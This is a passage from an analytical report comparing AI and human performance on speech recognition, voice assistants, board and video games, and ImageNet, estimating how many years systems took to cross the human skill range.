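IBM also noted that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the training data. Acoustic models are good at memorising voices, so this overlap could give them an advantage. Stolcke and Droppo compared the two groups and found that Microsoft's system had an average error rate of 5.9% on the familiar speakers and 7.5% on the four new ones. The human transcribers, who had not trained on any of these voices, averaged 6.0% and 7.7%, so the four new speakers were probably just harder to understand. But four people are too few to rule out a small advantage from memorisation, which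 would be enough to change the result, since the overall human and machine error rates differed by only a tenth of a percentage point.

The system and the transcribers made similar errors. Speakers who were hard for the system were usually hard for the transcribers too, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. Stolcke and Droppo also showed visitors at a speech conference a human and a machine transcript of the same utterance, both marked against the correct version, and asked which was the human one. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. The clearest difference was in small noises. On Switchboard, the system wrote something like "uh-huh" for "uh" 29 times, while the transcribers did so four times. In conversation, people use "uh" to tell the other person to wait and "uh-huh" to tell them to go on.

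In August 2017 Microsoft reached 5.1% on Switchboard, equal to Appen's best transcriber. It reported no new result for CallHome.

### CallHome and the corrected transcripts

A recogniser matched Appen's best CallHome transcript almost four years later. Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021), in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, reported error rates of 4.3% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. They had tuned some of the system's settings on these same recordings, which makes the error rates slightly too low. The error rate was 4.6% on Switchboard calls from another evaluation, so the tuning probably had little effect.

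CallHome took longer partly because the training data suited it badly. Only 15 of the 1,975 hours that IBM used in 2015 were CallHome calls, and nearly all the rest were conversations between strangers. More data also helped CallHome more than Switchboard. In 2021, IBM's new methods, with about 300 hours of training speech, had an error rate of 5.0% on Switchboard, slightly better than Microsoft's 2017 system with about 2,000 hours, but 10.0% on CallHome. Going from 300 to 2,000 hours cut the error rate by 14% on Switchboard and 32% on CallHome.

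Recognisers also became much faster in these years. Microsoft's 2016 ResNet needed 11.7 seconds to process one second of speech on an ordinary processor without a graphics chip. One of IBM's 2021 networks needed 0.12 seconds on a single processor core. Earlier record-setting systems had to wait for the end of an utterance before transcribing it. *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech* (Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel, 2020) reported a word error rate of 5.0% on Switchboard with a delay of about one second.

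By then, errors in the official transcripts accounted for much of the remaining error rate. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a professional linguist listen to the recordings again and correct the transcripts. Most of the corrections were to contractions. The official files always split "I'm" into "I am", so a single mistake could count twice. In their test, IBM's 2021 system had an error rate of 4.6% with the original files and rules. Newer scoring rules and the corrected transcripts lowered this to 2.7%, and more lenient treatment of hesitations and noises such as "uh-huh" lowered it to 2.3%.

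They scored commercial recognisers and paid human services in the same way. In the table, precision is the share of words in the transcript that are correct, so it ignores words the transcriber left out.

| Transcriber | Word error rate | Precision | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's 2021 research system | 2.3% | 98.1% | – |
| TranscribeMe (people, verbatim service) | 4.3% | 97.5% | $2.75 |
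| Microsoft's commercial recogniser | 4.5% | 96.4% | 3.3¢ |
| Rev.com (people) | 4.8% | 97.3% | $1.25 |
| Amazon's commercial recogniser | 5.0% | 96.1% | 4.8¢ |
| Google's commercial recogniser | 6.4% | 95.3% | 7.2¢ |
| IBM's older commercial recogniser | 9.7% | 93.0% | 4.0¢ |

The research system made about half as many errors as the better human service. It received the recordings already cut into utterances, an advantage that lowered the commercial recognisers' error rates by up to 1.3 points. Even with 1.3 points added, IBM's 2.3% error rate would still be lower than the human service's. The linguist could consult four human transcripts but no machine transcripts while making the corrections, so any bias probably favoured the human transcribers.

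This is good evidence that the IBM system was better than paid transcribers on this test, but it is less certain that it was better than the best of them. Faria and colleagues did not rescore the transcript by Appen's best transcriber, which had a 5.1% error rate. The corrections and rule changes halved the IBM system's error rate. If they also halved that transcriber's, it would be about 2.5%, almost the same as the IBM system's.

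The commercial products were not yet superhuman in 2022. Microsoft's product made slightly fewer errors in total than Rev.com's transcribers, but more of the words it wrote were wrong. It also cost about a fortieth as much.

The time recognisers took to go from matching the weaker human results to matching the best depends heavily on the calls. On Switchboard, they needed about 20 years to cut their error rate from 43% to 8.0%, the first result in the table to beat the 9.6% that earlier researchers found for quick human transcription of similar calls. They matched the best of Appen's careful transcribers only a little over two years later. On CallHome, recognisers took four and a half years to go from the level of Microsoft's transcribers to that of Appen's best. None of these studies tested beginners, so the time taken to cross the whole human range is unknown.

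Tests on read speech have compared recognisers with less expert transcribers. In 2015 Deep Speech 2, a neural recogniser, had an error rate of 5.3% on the LibriSpeech test, compared with 5.8% for crowd workers. On two sets of *Wall Street Journal* sentences, its error rates were 3.6% and 5.0%, while the workers' were 5.0% and 8.1%. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), which collects these results, notes that the comparison is cleaner than for conversation because the original text shows exactly what the speaker was meant to say. A recogniser had therefore passed ordinary transcribers on read speech about a year before the first claim that one had matched people on telephone calls.

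### Noise, accents and unusual voices

When Microsoft announced its 5.1% error rate, it also listed the remaining problems: noisy rooms with distant microphones, accents, and languages or speaking styles with little training data. Developers trained later recognisers on much more varied speech. OpenAI, for example, used hundreds of thousands of hours of it to train Whisper.

*Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) reviews comparisons between speech recognition systems and human listeners, which give mixed results. In a test on second-language English with artificial noise, the large version of Whisper was the only one of four systems to match or beat people, and it did so only when the noise was fairly weak. In another test, a later version of Whisper beat native listeners in most kinds of noise but only matched them in pub noise. Echoes alone raised Whisper's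 error rate by 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model's size.

Aldholmi also ran a new experiment with 40 Arabic sentences and the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. The listeners were 20 sighted students with normal hearing, ten people with hearing loss who took off their hearing aids, and ten blind people with normal hearing. They could replay each sentence as often as they liked. Noise levels are given as the ratio of speech to noise in decibels, so the speech has ten times the power of the noise at +10 and a tenth at −10. The table gives accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate.

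| Listener or system | +10 dB | +5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind listeners | 98% | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| Sighted listeners, normal hearing | 95% | 88% | 75% | 60% |
| Whisper | 94% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| TurboScribe, a commercial service | 92% | 82% | 65% | 50% |
| Listeners with hearing loss | 80% | 65% | 45% | 25% |

By these figures, both recognisers were well within the human range. They did not differ significantly from the sighted listeners and did far better than those with hearing loss, but in the loudest noise Whisper was 30 points behind the blind listeners.

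The exact numbers are uncertain because the groups were small and some of the results are inconsistent. The sighted listeners' error rate in the loudest noise is 40% overall, but 32% for commands and 18% for questions, which cannot average to 40%. The sentences were also scripted and carefully spoken. Aldholmi mentions other systems with error rates above 40% on Arabic without added noise, so the high scores here are weak evidence of performance on everyday speech or regional dialects.

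People keep a clearer lead when the words are hard to predict and the sound is damaged. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), volunteers wrote down New Jersey licence plate numbers from poor radio recordings. They did significantly better than Google's recogniser under all conditions tested, and the difference grew as bursts of transmission errors got longer. Plate numbers give a language model very little context. But Google's system was general-purpose, and the researchers expected that training it on plate numbers would help.

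Training a speech recogniser on one person's voice can help a great deal. *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria* describes a recogniser built for a single patient with severely impaired speech. It had the advantage of training on that patient's voice, and it identified 72.7% of 936 test utterances of 13 target words. Twelve rehabilitation professionals averaged 56.8%, and the best of them scored 73.1%, or 19 of 26 recordings.

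*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) tested a Czech recogniser personalised for a speaker whom strangers could not understand at all. Eight listeners who had never met the speaker averaged a character error rate of 118%, a measure that counts errors in letters instead of words. Four people who assist the speaker averaged 71%. The best of them had 42%, significantly better than the personalised recogniser. That assistant already knew what the speaker was likely to say and was used to understanding the voice from sound alone. For a speaker like this, a system can outperform most people long before it outperforms the person who knows the speaker best.

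### Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa

A voice assistant has to transcribe a request, work out what the person wants, and find the answer or carry out the command, so its success rate can't be calculated from its word error rate alone. If each word had an independent 5% chance of error, only about 60% of ten-word requests would be transcribed without a mistake. But many recognition errors involve words such as "a", "it" and "the", and these errors rarely change what the person is asking for. An assistant can also transcribe a request perfectly and still fail because it doesn't have the answer.

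The best-known scores come from the investment business. In June 2012 an analyst asked Siri 800 questions in a quiet room, and it answered 68% of them correctly. In December it answered 77%. The nine-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since a score of 68% on 800 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but a different choice of questions could explain it.

Loup Ventures, a venture capital firm, later tested several assistants on phones:

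| Assistant | July 2018 | August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 86% | 93% |
| Siri | 79% | 83% |
| Amazon's Alexa | 61% | 80% |

In 13 months, the share of questions that Google Assistant failed to answer correctly fell from 14% to 7%. Alexa's share fell from 39% to 20%, and Siri's only from 21% to 17%. These drops are large enough to suggest real progress, particularly for Alexa, but the questions and devices changed between tests, so some of the gain may come from changes in the test.

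Joining the two sets of tests would be a mistake for the same reason. Siri scored 77% in December 2012 and 79% in July 2018, which would suggest almost no improvement in five and a half years. But if the later questions were harder, Siri could have improved a lot and still scored about the same.

Neither tester gave the questions to people, so even Google Assistant's 93% cannot be called human-level or superhuman. A person answering from memory would probably miss many of the factual questions, but might answer nearly all of them with a search engine and enough time.

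## Ratings and matches in board games and video games

The testers of voice assistants had no human scores for comparison, but board-game programs have played people for more than sixty years. Chess also has a rating scale that runs from beginners to world champions, so it is a good game for checking whether programs' rate of improvement changes when they reach human levels.

### Chess from 1957 to 2020

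A traditional chess program scores a position by adding up features such as the remaining pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Programmers and strong players choose the features, and each has a weight. The program then looks ahead, assuming that each side will pick its best reply, and skips moves that cannot change its choice. If it has already found a move that keeps the game level, and another move would lose a rook, it doesn't need to check whether the other move is even worse. This method, called alpha-beta search, benefits from faster computers, which can look further ahead. Deep Blue and the much later Stockfish had very similar designs, according to Silver and colleagues.

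| Year | Best program | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | First complete chess program | about 800 |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 |
| 2020 | Leader of the Swedish list | 3558 |

The 1957 figure is the least reliable. AI Impacts took it from a chart in Hans Moravec's book *Robot* (1999), which gives no source. A 2002 chart, also without sources, shows a machine rated above 1,000 points in about 1950. The other ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard computers at tournament speed. The 1984 entry is the first on the association's list, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

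Deep Blue never appeared on that list. It beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, the first time a reigning world champion had lost a match to a computer, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025). But six games are weak evidence of who is stronger. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match.

Rybka's rating is based on many more games. In 2006 the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. Rybka's was 2902, and the Elo formula gives a player with that 51-point lead an expected score of 57%. Rybka's rating was also slightly above the human record of 2882, which Magnus Carlsen set in 2014.

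Both dates are defensible. In 1997 a computer first beat the world champion in a match under tournament conditions, but the 2006 rating is better evidence that programs had become stronger than every human player. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* gives 1997 as the year chess programs became superhuman, although the group measured its crossing time to 2006. Using 1997 instead shortens the crossing time from 49 years to 40. Deep Blue, which won the 1997 match, was a specially built machine, while Rybka, the program rated in 2006, ran on an ordinary computer.

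### The rate of improvement in chess

The average gain across the human range was

(2902 − 800) / (2006 − 1957) = 2102/49 ≈ 43 points a year

and the average gain after that was

(3558 − 2902) / (2020 − 2006) = 656/14 ≈ 47 points a year.

By these figures, chess programs did not improve more slowly after they passed the best human players. *Historic trends in chess AI* also found fairly regular progress on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018, with no single jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate.

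But the comparison depends on the unsourced figure for 1957. Between 1984 and 2006 the best rating on the Swedish list rose by 1,271 points, or about 58 a year. Compared with that, the later rate of 47 a year would be a slowdown of about a fifth. The figure of 58 is probably too high for the best machines of any kind, because the list left out the large research computers of the 1980s, which were stronger than the home machine that led it in 1984.

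The rates are less certain because the Swedish association started using a much faster computer for some programs in 2008. The average program on its list gained about 120 points that year. AI Impacts judged that this unusually large jump, equal to about four years of normal progress, came partly from the hardware and partly from a better version of Rybka. If the faster computer had added 120 points to Rybka's rating in 2006, the average gain would have been about 45 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and only 38 after that.

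Silver and colleagues noted that strong programs draw many of their games, which compresses the rating scale. Progress above human level may therefore have been faster than the ratings suggest.

The Swedish list is also based on games between programs, so its scale may have drifted from the human one. An error of 100 points would shift the crossing by about two years. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the crossing in 2005, when the program Shredder 9 led the list.

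Ratings do not show a long pause at human level under any of these corrections. Since 1984 they have risen by roughly 40 to 60 points a year both below and above that level, though a modest slowdown is possible.

### Draughts

Programs took almost as long to cross the human range in English draughts (checkers). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) draws mainly on Wikipedia and describes its data as somewhat unreliable. Christopher Strachey first ran a draughts program in 1951. Arthur Samuel demonstrated one on television in 1956, and by a later account it could easily beat novices.

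In 1994 the checkers program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Chinook took the title without winning a game in that match, so it was about as good as the best player in 1994 and may have become better only later. Counting from 1956, programs took about 38 years to reach that level.

Draughts also has a limit on how well a program can play. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer worked out how either side can force a draw from the starting position, so no program can do better than a draw against a perfect opponent. A program could still get better at beating people who make mistakes.

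### Go before AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu, for a beginner, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan.

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, and programs were probably better than human beginners by 1987. AI Impacts based the second date on informed guesses, because early programs rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings. Nearly thirty years after 1987, the best programs still played only at the level of strong amateurs.

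Go was harder for computers than chess partly because it has many more possible games. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, which gives roughly 35^80, or 10^123, sequences of moves. In Go, with about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, the number is about 10^360. No computer could search all the possibilities in either game, but chess programs could stop early and score the position by its features. *Learning to Play* notes that nobody found rules of thumb that worked well enough for Go.

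Monte Carlo methods gave programmers another way to judge a position. The program plays the game out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counts the wins. Each of these playouts is called a rollout. If Black wins 60 of 100 rollouts after one move and 45 of 100 after another, the first move looks better, even though the program has no rules for judging territory or weak groups. Programs using simple rollouts played only at the level of weak amateurs.

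In 2006 researchers combined rollouts with a search tree. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, records each move's results and runs more rollouts on the moves that have done well. Go programs that combined it with simple models that predicted human experts' moves reached strong amateur level. One of the best, Pachi, ranked 2 amateur dan on an internet server and ran 100,000 simulations per move.

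### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described how DeepMind's AlphaGo improved this search with two kinds of neural network. A policy network estimates how likely each legal move is to be good, and a value network estimates who will win from a given position.

DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games on the internet server. The network picked the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. The researchers then trained a copy through self-play, having it play against earlier versions of itself and strengthening the choices that led to wins. This copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi without looking ahead.

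The value network was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but have the same winner, so a network trained on whole human games memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. The researchers solved this by generating 30 million games of self-play and training on only one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

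To choose a move, AlphaGo runs many simulations from the current position. At each step, the simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P/(1 + N)

where Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is its probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose one move has a probability of 0.40 and nine earlier tries, while another has a probability of 0.10 and no tries. The value of P/(1 + N) is 0.04 for the favourite and 0.10 for the neglected move. Unless the favourite's results so far are clearly better, the search now tries the other one.

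At the end of this path, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick rollout and uses the average to update Q for every move on the path. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has tried most often. The full program won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only rollouts or only the value network.

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest of those programs, after giving it four free moves at the start.

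### AlphaGo's matches and versions

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full-sized Go board without a handicap. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol 4–1. A third version won all 60 online games it played against top professionals in January 2017, and in May AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

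In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared the versions of AlphaGo in a tournament with five seconds per move. A TPU is a Google chip built for neural networks, and a GPU is a graphics chip.

| Version | Main change | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Policy and value networks added to tree search | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
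| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Larger networks; value network trained on AlphaGo's own fast games | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | One network for both jobs, trained first on human games and then by self-play with search | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No human games, hand-made features or rollouts | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo would be unrealistically high, so the researchers included the matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players. Those matches had only ten games in total, so the comparison with human players is still imprecise.

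The 60 online wins are the strongest evidence that AlphaGo was superhuman. Even a player with a 95% chance of winning each game would have only about a 5% chance of winning 60 in a row. The match with Lee is much weaker evidence, since an equally strong program would have won at least four of the five games about 19% of the time.

AI Impacts dates superhuman play in Go to 2017, when AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that played Ke Jie. It argues that if the earlier version could beat Ke in more than 11% of games, AlphaGo Zero would probably beat him in more than half. The argument depends on results carrying over from one opponent to another, which Elo ratings also assume.

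Progress in Go was very uneven. Programs took more than 30 years to go from weak to superhuman, but only 15 months separated the first win over a professional from the 60 straight wins. AlphaGo's rating rose by 1,714 points in those 15 months, or about 1,370 a year, roughly 30 times the rate in chess. Draws compress chess ratings, so the true difference may be smaller, but it is too large to come from the rating scale alone. It also didn't come from using more hardware during play, because AlphaGo Master ran on a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee.

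### AlphaGo Zero's training run

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only from self-play. Its single network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the winner, v. Before each move in a practice game, a tree search examines the position and produces its own probabilities, π, which usually favour better moves than p does. At the end of the game, the program records the actual result, z, as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training then changes the network's weights, θ, to make this quantity smaller:

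(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The part (z − v)² is large when the network misjudges the winner. If it predicts 0.6 and the player loses, the penalty is 2.56, compared with 0.16 if the player wins. The sum over all legal moves raises the penalty when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search preferred. The last part keeps the weights small, which makes memorisation less likely. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

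The researchers described its progress over three days:

| Training time | Playing strength |
|---|---|
| Start | Random moves |
| 3 hours | Concentrates on capturing stones, like a human beginner |
| 19 hours | Shows the basics of keeping groups alive, influence and territory |
| Within 24 hours | Stronger than the same kind of network trained on human games |
| 36 hours | Stronger than AlphaGo Lee |
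| 72 hours | Beats AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 |

In this run, AlphaGo Zero went from beginner-like play to surpassing the program that beat Lee Sedol in about 33 hours. The starting point is approximate because it comes from the researchers' description of one fast practice game. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are long capturing sequences, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

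The run took 4.9 million practice games. Silver and colleagues reported using 64 graphics chips and 19 parameter servers to update the network, but did not report how much hardware played the games. At about 0.4 seconds a move and an assumed 200 moves a game, a single machine would need more than 12 years to play them all. Finishing in three days would take about 1,500 machines in parallel.

The version of AlphaGo Zero with a rating of 5,185 had a larger network and trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Without searching ahead during play, its network had a rating of 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, so search added more than 2,100 points.

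### AlphaZero's training runs

AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, shogi and Go, with one set of rules for training and no tricks specific to Go. DeepMind first published its results in a 2017 preprint. After months of revision during peer review, which VentureBeat reported, a new version appeared in *Science* in December 2018. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, gave a much longer training time for Go:

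| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program to pass | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Lee |
| Time to pass it, 2017 | 4 hours | under 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Time to pass it, 2018 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 30 hours |
| Full training run, 2017 | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Full training run, 2018 | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |

The eight hours often quoted for Go come from the preprint, while the peer-reviewed figure is 30 hours. With 5,000 TPUs playing the practice games, 30 hours equals 150,000 chip-hours, or about 17 years on one chip. The full 13 days equal almost 180 years.

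In its 2017 chess training run, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, spending about 40 milliseconds on each move. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

The *Science* paper also reported a more thorough test of AlphaZero against Stockfish. In the preprint's match, each side had a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions. The new match allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839, a score of 57%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 52 points, roughly half the 100 points implied by the earlier match. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves.

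AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It also won a match in which it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. But the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the number of positions does not measure how much computation each one used.

*Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. Its chess results show that one method could repeat in hours the progress that had taken programmers decades and a great deal of expert advice. Programs had surpassed people at chess long before AlphaZero, so its results don't show how long that took.

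### What a training curve leaves out

A training curve shows how strong a system becomes as a particular method runs on particular hardware. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly from random play to far above the best human players, without learning from human games. Silver and colleagues reported that all their independent runs of AlphaZero reached similar strength, so its strength did not depend on one lucky run.

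Training time depends heavily on the number of chips. On the four TPUs that AlphaZero used in its matches, the practice games it needed to pass Stockfish would have taken almost seven months. Using more chips can therefore make a curve of strength against hours steeper, even if the method does not change.

Most of the research also happened before the timed period began. Samuel's draughts program learned from experience in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro trained a backgammon program by self-play to master level in 1994. Attempts to do the same in other games were less successful for a long time. NeuroGo, from 1996, reached only weak amateur level. NeuroChess, from 1995, learned to evaluate positions with a neural network but won only 13% of its games against an ordinary chess program. KnightCap later reached human master level, and by 2015 the self-taught program Giraffe played about as well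 as an international master.

Besides self-play, AlphaGo Zero relied on a tree search method from 2006 and a ResNet, a type of network that Microsoft had also used for speech. Switching to a ResNet improved AlphaGo by more than 600 Elo points, and using one network both to choose moves and to predict the winner added about another 600. Without these improvements, the same 36 hours of training would have produced a much weaker program.

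The curve also leaves out the work of preparing the run, as well as earlier failures and abandoned designs. DeepMind chose AlphaGo Zero's search settings using a network from a preliminary run, whose training time is not included in the 36 hours. AlphaZero then reused those settings for all three games. Predicting progress on a new task requires knowing whether a suitable method already exists, which a training curve from another task doesn't show.

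### StarCraft II, Dota 2 and poker

Unlike chess and Go players, who can see the whole position, players of StarCraft II, Dota 2 and poker can't see some of the information their opponents have. The matches that made AI systems famous in these three games were played under special conditions.

StarCraft II is a war game in which both players act at the same time. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. All ten games used the same map and only one of the game's three races, which Wünsch did not usually play. AlphaStar could also see all visible parts of the map at once, while human players have to move a camera. A version that had to use the camera lost a live game to Komincz in January 2019.

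DeepMind later tested AlphaStar under conditions closer to those of human players, with a camera view and a limit on its rate of actions. It played all three races on the public server and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. Some people were still better, so AI Impacts (2020) describes StarCraft programs as having gone from beginner to high professional level in about twenty years, and doesn't call them superhuman.

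In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. The teams could choose from only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, so they had far fewer combinations to prepare for than in the full game. The rules also excluded abilities that create extra units to control, and the system received the state of the game as data instead of reading a screen. Two games are a small sample, but OpenAI then let the public play against the system under similar restrictions, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. Together, these results are good evidence that the system was very strong at the restricted game.

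Poker matches need far more games because the cards add a lot of luck. In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. Both players started every hand with the same number of chips, so the match did not test how well Libratus could adjust to having far more or fewer chips than its opponent, as players must in a tournament.

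Pluribus, which Carnegie Mellon and Facebook presented in 2019, extended this to six players. It beat professionals over 10,000 hands, again with equal chips at the start of each hand. These matches give a reasonable date for superhuman play in two forms of poker, but the crossing time is unknown because there is no date for when programs reached beginner level.

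## How many years the human range took in different tasks

Poker has no crossing time because developers rarely tested early programs against beginners. For several other tasks, AI Impacts looked for the dates when AI reached each end of the human range, and published most of the results as short case studies in October 2020. The crossing times range from three years for ImageNet to 49 for chess. But they rest on very different human standards, with the top of the range set by the highest rating ever recorded in chess and by the performance of a person with about a day's practice in ImageNet.

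### How AI Impacts dated the crossings

The researchers choose a performance measure and two human scores, one for beginner level and one for the top of the human range. They look for the first AI system to pass each level and calculate the time between the two dates.

The measure of skill depends on what records exist. For chess, AI Impacts used Elo ratings, counting 800 as beginner level. For draughts and StarCraft, it looked at whether programs could beat people of roughly known strength. For Go, it combined estimated ranks for the early programs with match results for the later ones.

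| Task | Beginner level | Top level | Crossing time | Top level used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years | Highest human rating |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years | World champion |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years | Top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 years | Strong professional |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | One trained annotator |

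The StarCraft figure covers only the range up to high professional level. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives it as about 21 years, but the study's dates are 20 years apart.

Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina, doesn't belong in the table because systems started near the top of the range. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* found that the first algorithm, from 1996, was already just below expert level, and that Google's reached expert level in 2016. The study describes this as about ten years, although its dates are twenty years apart.

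*AI Performance on Human Tasks* applied the same steps to limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The program Loki played better than average in 1997, and another program, Cepheus, became practically unbeatable in 2015. That took 18 years, but crossing the whole human range must have taken longer because Loki was already above average.

### ImageNet from 2010 to 2017

AI Impacts tested five untrained people on ImageNet, and their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%. The beginner level is their median, 19%. The top level is 5.1%, the error rate of the better-trained of the contest organisers' two annotators. The other annotator's error rate was 12.0%.

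| Year | Best top-5 error | Human level passed that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | none |
| 2011 | 25.8% | worst of the five untrained people (26%) |
| 2012 | 15.3% | median untrained person (19%) |
| 2013 | 11.2% | less-trained annotator (12.0%) |
| 2014 | 6.7% | best of the five untrained people (11%) |
| 2015 | 3.6% | better-trained annotator (5.1%) |

The best systems of 2012 and 2013 learned partly from images outside the contest's training set. Without such images, the best error rates were 16.4% and 11.7%, which doesn't change any of the dates. For 2015, AI Impacts cites the 4.5% error rate of a single Microsoft network, which also gives the same date.

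One entry, AlexNet, produced the whole improvement in 2012. It was a convolutional neural network, which learns small pattern detectors from examples and applies them across the whole picture. Earlier entries had relied on hand-designed visual features. The next-best team had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, though the organisers had changed some of the categories. By 2014 all the leading teams used convolutional networks.

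The three-year figure is the time AI took to go from the level of the median untrained person to that of the better-trained annotator. Other pairs of levels give times from one to six years. The last column below uses an error rate of about 2.5%, half that of the better-trained annotator. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats this as the superhuman level and gives 2017 as the year AI reached it.

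| Starting level | Until better than the less-trained annotator | Until better than the better-trained annotator | Until half the better-trained annotator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst untrained person | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Median untrained person | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
| Best untrained person | – | 1 year | 3 years |

There is a case for the stricter standard. Of the 204 images that both annotators labelled, they both got only 2.4% wrong. Two people working together might do slightly worse than that, because they would have to agree on five guesses. Still, the result suggests that people can do noticeably better than a 5.1% error rate.

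### The people behind the ImageNet levels

The best untrained person did slightly better than the less-trained annotator, so these levels are rough. AI Impacts recruited its five people from its own staff and their friends, and acknowledged that they were not a random sample. The less-trained annotator labelled only 258 images, so the 12.0% error rate has a standard error of two percentage points, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 16%.

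Even the better-trained annotator practised on only 500 images, which takes around eight hours at the organisers' average pace of about one image a minute. Chess champions practise for many years. AI Impacts gives 1500 as the rating of an average chess player, and the home machine that led the Swedish list in 1984 was already rated 1631. If the chess crossing is measured only up to an average player, it took at most 27 years instead of 49, and it would have taken hardly any time if measured up to someone with one day's practice.

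More practice would probably have lowered the annotator's 5.1% error rate. About 24% of the errors came from not realising that the right category was on the list. Without them, the rate would have been 3.9%. Microsoft's best result in December 2015 was 3.6%, so systems would still have passed this level in 2015. Another 37% of the errors involved fine distinctions, such as telling apart the contest's more than 120 dog breeds. Without either type of error, the rate would have been about 2%, which systems would have passed in 2017 at the earliest.

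So people's ImageNet scores differ largely because some people know more about the category list and about dogs, though almost anyone can see that a photograph shows a dog. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024), an article on MIT research, argues that progress across the human range is hard to judge unless a test controls for the difficulty of its images. If most images are easy, people's scores are close together, and a modest improvement can take a system from the worst human score to the best.

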